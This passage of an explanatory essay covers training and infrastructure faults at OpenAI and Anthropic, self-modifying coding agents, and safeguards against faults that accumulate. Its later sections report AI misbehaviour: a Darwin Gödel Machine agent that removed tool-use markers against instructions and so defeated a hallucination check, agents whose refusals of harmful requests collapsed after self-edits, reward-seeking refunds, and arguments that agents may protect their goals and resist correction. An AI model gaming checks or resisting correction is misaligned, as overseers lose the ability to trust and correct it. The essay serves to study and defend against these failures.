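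However, anyone who read a few of GPT-2's continuations would have seen the problem. A simple automatic test before training could also have caught it. The program would calculate the full objective for texts that people had already judged, and stop if the bad ones scored higher than the good ones.

Some writers on AI safety have proposed designing goals so that a reversal leads to something harmless. The designer adds a decoy, such as making a meaningless object, and scores it worse than any real harm. Suppose an AI can spend each hour doing good, which scores 1, doing harm, which scores −1, or making a meaningless object, which scores −10. Normally it does good. If the sign of the score flips, making an object scores 10 and doing harm scores only 1, so the AI makes objects.

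For GPT-2, the decoy could have been a nonsense phrase that raters always marked as worst, which the reversed model would then probably have repeated. But a decoy helps only if the error reverses its score too. The bug at OpenAI seems to have left one part of the objective working normally, so a decoy in that part would have given no protection. A powerful AI that made useless objects could also do harm by using up resources that people need.

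An error that slightly favours one unwanted habit is more likely to survive testing and reach the public than a complete reversal, which is easy to recognise once someone looks.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI found such an error in its more recent models, which kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of several that ChatGPT users could choose. In 76.2% of the training datasets that OpenAI examined, the reward also tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

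Answers written with ChatGPT's Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of its responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in them as in other answers. The habit also spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused its models' text as training material. A model that had learned to mention goblins wrote examples containing them, and later training on those examples strengthened the habit.

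In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI first noticed that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger one in GPT-5.4. By then it had already begun to train GPT-5.5, which also overused the word. The cause was not a sign error like the one in GPT-2, and a single "goblin" in an answer did no harm. But a reward that slightly favoured flattery or careless code could spread those behaviours in the same way, and users might find them harder to notice.

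### Three faults in Claude

The errors in GPT-2 and the goblin models were in the weights. A model with correct weights can also give worse answers if there are faults in the software that routes requests to servers or turns the model's probabilities into words. This happened to Claude, Anthropic's language model, in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in time.

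One error sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing servers for long inputs of up to a million tokens, and from 5 August about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to them by mistake. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more there, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic did not explain why these servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. Like Knight Capital's eighth server, they were set up for different work from the requests they received.

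About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 messages would have a 33% chance of having at least one misrouted. The chances were not independent, though, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. Some users therefore had repeated trouble while others had none.

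The stray characters came from a configuration error. On 25 August Anthropic changed the settings on servers that use TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed them up sometimes gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might get a Thai or Chinese word in the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected three models, and Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

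The compiler fault is the most complicated. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, it considers only the most likely tokens, usually enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. Sorting all the tokens takes time, so Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k, which finds the most likely tokens but may miss some of the less likely ones.

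In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token. The model calculated probabilities in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but the compiler ran some operations in 32 bits because that was faster. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most likely. In a simplified example, one part calculates the highest probability as 0.501, while another rounds the same number to 0.5. If the program keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.501, it discards the most likely one.

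Anthropic added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, it corrected the mismatch with new code and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug that sometimes made approximate top-k return completely wrong results. The bug appeared only with certain model settings and numbers of requests processed together. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

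Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 97%, "located" 2% and "a" 1%. If the software mistakenly drops "Paris", the other two split all the probability, and "located" rises to 67%. The answer may then continue "located on the Seine" and name Paris a few words later.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Before each change, Anthropic ran standard sets of questions and safety tests, and tried the new software on a small group of servers. These checks did not reveal the faults, partly because Claude often recovered from a single bad token and could still reach the right final answer.

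Normal variation in test scores also hides small faults. If a model that is working properly has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, its score typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server, and this spoils half of the correct answers it would have given to them, the score falls by only about 0.3 points. With 16% of questions misrouted, the score would fall by more than 6 points, but only if the test requests were routed in the same way as users' requests.

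Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones until late in the month. The three faults caused different symptoms on different systems, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine load-balancing change made that day. On 9 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had fixed two faults and was still investigating complaints about another model. It denied ever deliberately reducing quality to cope with demand.

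Anthropic corrected the routing and replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, accepting a small loss of speed. It added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working software from broken software. It also promised to run evaluations continuously on the servers that handle users' requests, which could catch a routing error.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent absence of unit tests, small automatic tests of individual functions. A unit test that compared approximate top-k with exact sorting might have found the compiler fault, but only if it used the settings that triggered the bug. Because the bug also depended on neighbouring operations, the function could have passed when tested alone. Testing individual functions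 would not have found the routing error.

### Later faults at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming agent, Codex. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large cause. One of the smaller problems was a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose, so that its output fits a required format. The bug made some answers switch language mid-sentence, much as Claude's had, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

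In spring 2026, Claude Code users again complained for weeks about poor answers. The weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes, one of which was a deliberate decision in March to make Claude reason less by default. Anthropic reversed that decision after users objected.

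Another was a bug in a feature that saved computing time. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. It became forgetful and repeated itself. The bug got through unit tests, tests of the whole system, and code reviews by people and software. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce.

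The remaining cause was a line Anthropic added to Claude's standing instructions on 16 April, telling the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a wider range of tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed that this line lowered performance by 3%, and they deleted it on 20 April. Anthropic changed the instructions, which are core code, on purpose, but did not mean to make Claude worse at programming. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions.

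Faults that stop a service are easier to notice. When a configuration change at OpenAI prevented an internal service from retrieving users' data, logins and other requests failed across ChatGPT, Codex and the developer API.

### Finding and repairing the fault

A checksum of the weights would not have revealed the problem in either GPT-2 or Claude, but a developer can look for the cause by running the same weights with different software or on different hardware. The fault is probably in the original software or hardware if the answers improve, and more likely in the weights if the answers are equally bad everywhere. Anthropic's engineers made a similar comparison for approximate top-k and found that a short program that failed on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors.

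The repair also differs. If the weights are sound, correcting the surrounding software restores good answers immediately, but if they have learned the wrong thing, the developer must go back to an earlier saved version or train the model further. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5. For Codex, it added a standing instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures, though the habit remained in the weights. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

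## AI agents that rewrite their own code

People wrote the faulty updates to Claude and the reversed reward in GPT-2. A self-modifying agent is an AI system that edits its own program, tools, memory, instructions or weights and then runs the edited version.

A self-modifying agent's code can change by accident if a bit flips while the agent saves a file, or if the agent replaces the wrong line because its record of its own code is out of date, as ftrace's was. An agent can also make the edit it planned and get an effect that neither it nor its developers intended. For example, it might shorten its instructions to save time and remove the instruction to ask before deleting files. Most of the evidence concerns planned edits with unintended effects. A log usually shows what the agent changed, but the unintended effects are harder to notice.

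### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a programming agent that improves its own program. It starts with a language model and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few descendants have the best chance, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
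2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent edits its own program to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if its program runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise it discards the agent.

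A new agent can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, as two of the best agent's ancestors did. An agent can edit everything in its own program, including its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps. It can't edit the language model's weights, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

One of these edits made accidental edits less likely. The original tool overwrote whole files, but a later agent replaced it with a command that replaces a single passage and stops if that passage is missing or appears more than once. Like the corrected version of ftrace, the command checks the existing contents before it writes.

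After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The language model stayed the same in each experiment, so the gains came from the program around it. They also carried over to a newer model. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

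### Hyperagents

The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure for deciding what to change, which was written for programming tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. A hyperagent contains one program that does a task and another that makes the edits, and it can rewrite either. The model's weights and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

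| Task | Score of the first agent | Score of the best agent (median of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Polyglot programming exercises | 0.084 | 0.267 |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Writing a reward that trains a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored zero on papers because it answered in the wrong format. If the conference had accepted half the papers, random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5, so much of the later gain may come from learning the format.

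The editing program did improve, however. The researchers used editing programs that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots to produce agents that grade mathematical proofs. Within 50 rounds, the median score reached 0.62 with the evolved programs but was still zero with the original. The advantage shrank when the system had 200 rounds and could keep rewriting its editing program. It then reached 0.64 starting from the evolved program and 0.61 starting from the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

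Some hyperagents kept notes on their own edits. In one run, an agent judged papers with 61% accuracy, but a later edit made its successor accept 94% of them, and accuracy fell to 52%. The notes recorded that the edit had gone too far, and the next edit added explicit grounds for rejection. The agent could respond because the test measured accuracy. The scores would not have shown a side effect that the test didn't measure.

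Other agents edit themselves while they work. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its program as it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools during a task. With such designs, edited code may be used on real tasks before anyone has tested it.

### Proof or test?

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after a stricter design. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 paper *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will serve its goal. Its initial code contains axioms, statements treated as true, about its hardware, its own code and its goal. The program searches systematically for such a proof and makes the rewrite when it finds one.

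According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), the proof must also show that the machine would gain nothing by continuing to look for a better rewrite. An essay on the history of AI, *2006* (2007), points out that a rewrite could even destroy the part of the program that searches for proofs, provided the machine has proved that this serves its goal.

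Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so they used a test instead. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent built on one language model but hinder an agent built on another, and no known theory predicts which effect it will have.

A valid proof does not guarantee its conclusion if an axiom is false. For example, an axiom might state that the processor calculates powers correctly, but the machine might have a defective core like Facebook's, which calculated some powers incorrectly. A rewrite that depends on such a calculation could be provably useful and still fail. The processor could also miscalculate while checking the proof. A designer could write axioms that allow for random hardware errors, but the proof would then cover only the errors the designer had described.

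The goal can be wrong too. If the machine had been given GPT-2's reversed reward as its goal, it could have proved that writing more explicit text was an improvement.

A test runs the new code on a real processor, so it can reveal hardware faults that no axiom covers. But it checks only the cases it includes, and normal variation in scores can hide small faults, as with Claude's evaluations. On a random sample of 60 tasks, an agent that can solve half of all tasks typically scores within about 6.5 percentage points of 50%, so an edit that lowers its ability by two points could easily appear to raise it.

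### Misevolution

A test also can't detect the loss of something it doesn't measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to safety when agents change themselves to do better at their tasks. It calls harmful and unintended results "misevolution" and examines four ways it can occur.

| Route | What the agent changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | its weights, by training on tasks it had generated | all the models gave fewer safe answers, and one ended at 59.5% |
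| Memory | its notes on strategies from earlier work | it refused 54.4% of harmful programming requests, down from 99.4% |
| Tools | small programs that it wrote and reused | 65.5% of test cases ended unsafely, on average across eight models |
| Workflow | the steps it followed to produce an answer | it refused 5.6% of harmful programming requests, down from 36.3% |

Safety declined gradually when models trained themselves, even though their training tasks contained nothing openly harmful. One model's share of safe answers ended at 59.5%. Extra safety training raised it to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. After training itself to operate a computer, another agent no longer avoided phishing websites.

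An agent with memory could change suddenly. A simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety score had collapsed, although its weights had not changed.

In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote misleading memories for seven language models. The models acted against the interests of the user or the company in an average of 71.8% of cases with these memories, and never without them. This shows how strongly agents rely on bad memories, but it does not show how often agents form such memories themselves.

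The result for tools has no earlier measurement to compare with, so it does not show a decline. The researchers designed each of the 25 test cases around a known type of security weakness, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. In one case, an agent wrote a tool for unpacking archives and later used it on an archive that could place files outside the chosen folder.

The workflow result came from a seemingly harmless change: the agent began to write three answers to each request and choose among them. When a request was harmful, it sometimes chose a detailed answer with working malicious code over a harmless simulation.

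A simple calculation predicts almost the same fall in refusals. If each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the agent refused only when all three were refusals, it would refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of requests, compared with the measured 5.6%. Answers to the same request aren't fully independent, so the close match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how an ordinary quality check can remove most refusals without any change to the model.

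Simple warnings helped only partly. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the step that chose among the three answers raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

A later paper, *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), reports that the success rate of simulated teams of AI agents fell from 87.3% to 50.6% as their behaviour drifted. The limitations section mentions data from financial services and observation periods of up to 18 months, but according to the methods section, the data came from 847 simulated workflows with synthetic labels, and the 18 months were simulated too. The figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and can't show how often real agents drift.

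### How faults accumulate

Suppose each edit that an agent accepts has a probability *q* of containing a fault that nobody detects, and that the edits are independent. One edit is free of such faults with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* edits are all free of them with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The probability of at least one undetected fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

| Chance of a fault per edit (*q*) | After 100 edits | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
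|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

To keep the risk below 5% over 1,000 edits, *q* has to be below about one in 19,500. These values are illustrative. *q* depends on the agent and the test. If 2% of edits contain a fault and the test catches 95% of those, about one accepted edit in 1,000 has an undetected fault. In a system with many branches, *n* counts only the edits made by an agent and its ancestors, because the agent doesn't inherit edits from other branches.

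The formula assumes that faults stay forever, but later edits can remove them. Suppose each new edit has a 1% chance of removing any given fault. With *q* = 0.001, an agent would have an average of 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 faults in the long run. The chance of having at least one fault would level off at about 9.5% instead of rising towards 100%.

Faults that lower an agent's score are more likely to be repaired, because the system favours agents with high scores. This depends on selection, as does the error threshold for programs that copy themselves, so a fault that doesn't affect the score can survive indefinitely. Testing on better tasks doesn't reliably remove old faults either. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that flaws agents had learned from bad tests often persisted after further improvement on clean ones.

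Faults can also come in groups. For example, an agent that misunderstands one of its own functions might make ten faulty edits as a result. If faults always come in groups of ten, but the average is still one per 1,000 edits, the chance of at least one fault after 1,000 edits falls from 63% to about 9.5%. An agent that does have faults will have at least ten. If the same language model also reviews the edits, it may miss all of them because it shares the misunderstanding.

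The formula is least accurate when an edit damages the test. With the numbers above, losing the test would raise *q* from 0.001 to 0.02, because nothing would catch the 2% of edits that are faulty. The chance of at least one undetected fault in the next 100 edits would then rise from 9.5% to 87%.

In an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's edit to its own code defeated a check for invented tool results. The language model sometimes claimed to have run a tool and made up the result. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program put special markers in its log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. The researchers scored agents partly on how rarely this happened.

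One agent reached a perfect score after two edits. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check found nothing. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", and it's hard to tell from the code alone whether the agent was trying to avoid the check. The researchers had hidden the checking code, but the agent could edit the program that wrote the markers.

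### Would an agent protect its own goals?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently capable agent would try to prevent accidental changes to its goals. Such an agent judges every possible future by its present goals, including futures in which those goals have changed. For example, an agent whose goal is to make accurate maps might foresee that a fault could make it prefer attractive ones. It would make fewer accurate maps after such a fault, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the fault, perhaps by keeping backups and comparing itself with them.

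The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) lists goal protection among the aims that safety researchers expect capable agents to share, along with self-preservation and resource acquisition.

The argument fits Schmidhuber's machine well, because it has an explicit goal and checks every rewrite against it, but it fits current agents less well. A language model has no separate record of its goals to compare with a backup, and its tendency to refuse harmful requests is spread through its weights and instructions. The agent whose refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% had itself written the notes that caused the fall. Shao and colleagues discovered the change by testing the agent before and after.

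An agent also can't protect a goal that has already changed. Omohundro's reasoning implies that if a fault made the map-maker prefer attractive maps, the agent would have a motive to protect that preference, even from developers who wanted to restore the old one.

Developers may want to change an agent's goals even when no accident has occurred, and an agent that protects its goals may resist those changes too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue that an agent could lose its ability to learn from correction without any hostile intent. Suppose an agent learns from both its task scores and human corrections, and the corrections tend to lower its scores. An edit that reduces the influence of corrections will then look like an improvement. The agent will still do its tasks well, but each correction will change it less. Their evidence comes from a small synthetic study, and they do not claim to have shown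 the effect in deployed systems.

Omohundro's argument is a reason to expect capable agents to check themselves for damage, but developers can't count on those checks to preserve the goals they intended.

### Which safeguard addresses which fault

| Safeguard | Fault it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A checksum of each saved version | changes to stored code between runs | faults already present when the agent saved the code |
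| A fixed evaluator that the agent can't edit | edits that lower the measured score | effects it does not measure, and false evidence from the agent |
| Saved earlier versions | any change to the agent, once someone finds it | faults that nobody finds, and harm already done elsewhere |
| Independent rebuilding | errors made by the processor or tool that built the program | mistakes in the source code |
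| Human review | mistakes that a reader can recognise in an edit | changes in weights, and faults that appear only when edits interact |

A fixed evaluator must rely on evidence the agent can't alter. In the case of the missing markers, the researchers could have recorded each use of a tool from outside the agent's program. The evaluator also has to measure everything developers want to keep, so if an agent is trying to get better at programming, they should test its refusals as well as its code. Wang, Dorchen and Jin also propose checking how strongly a set of corrections still affects the agent after it edits itself.

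Researchers may give up some of this protection to let agents improve further. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran preliminary experiments in which hyperagents could change how the system chose parents. They suggest letting future agents change the evaluation too, but acknowledge that keeping these parts fixed makes the experiments safer and more stable.

Saved versions let developers undo a bad edit and also helped the agents improve. Without its archive, the Darwin Gödel Machine had to build on its latest working version, so a poor edit made later progress harder. Developers can also bisect the saved versions to find the edit that introduced a fault, as Intel's engineers did with ftrace.

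Independent rebuilding addresses a problem that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. Roesner and Kohno summarise his example, in which an altered compiler adds a hidden weakness to other programs and copies the code that does this into every new version of itself. Recompiling from clean source code doesn't help if the altered compiler does the recompiling. An accidental fault in a compiler could persist in the same way if the fault copied itself into each new version.

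An agent that builds its own successor raises the same problem. As with ordinary programs, developers can compare two builds made on different hardware, but the second should come from a separate, unmodified system. If each system uses a language model to write the code from a description, the two programs will probably differ, so developers will have to compare how they behave instead.

Companies already have people review code that AI agents write for themselves. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code writes much of the code for its own later versions, and that people review it. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic stated that, by its own count, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure covers all kinds of code, not just changes to Claude, and doesn't measure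 how many faults reviewers miss. Reviewers missed at least one serious fault that spring, the bug that made Claude Code repeatedly delete its earlier reasoning.
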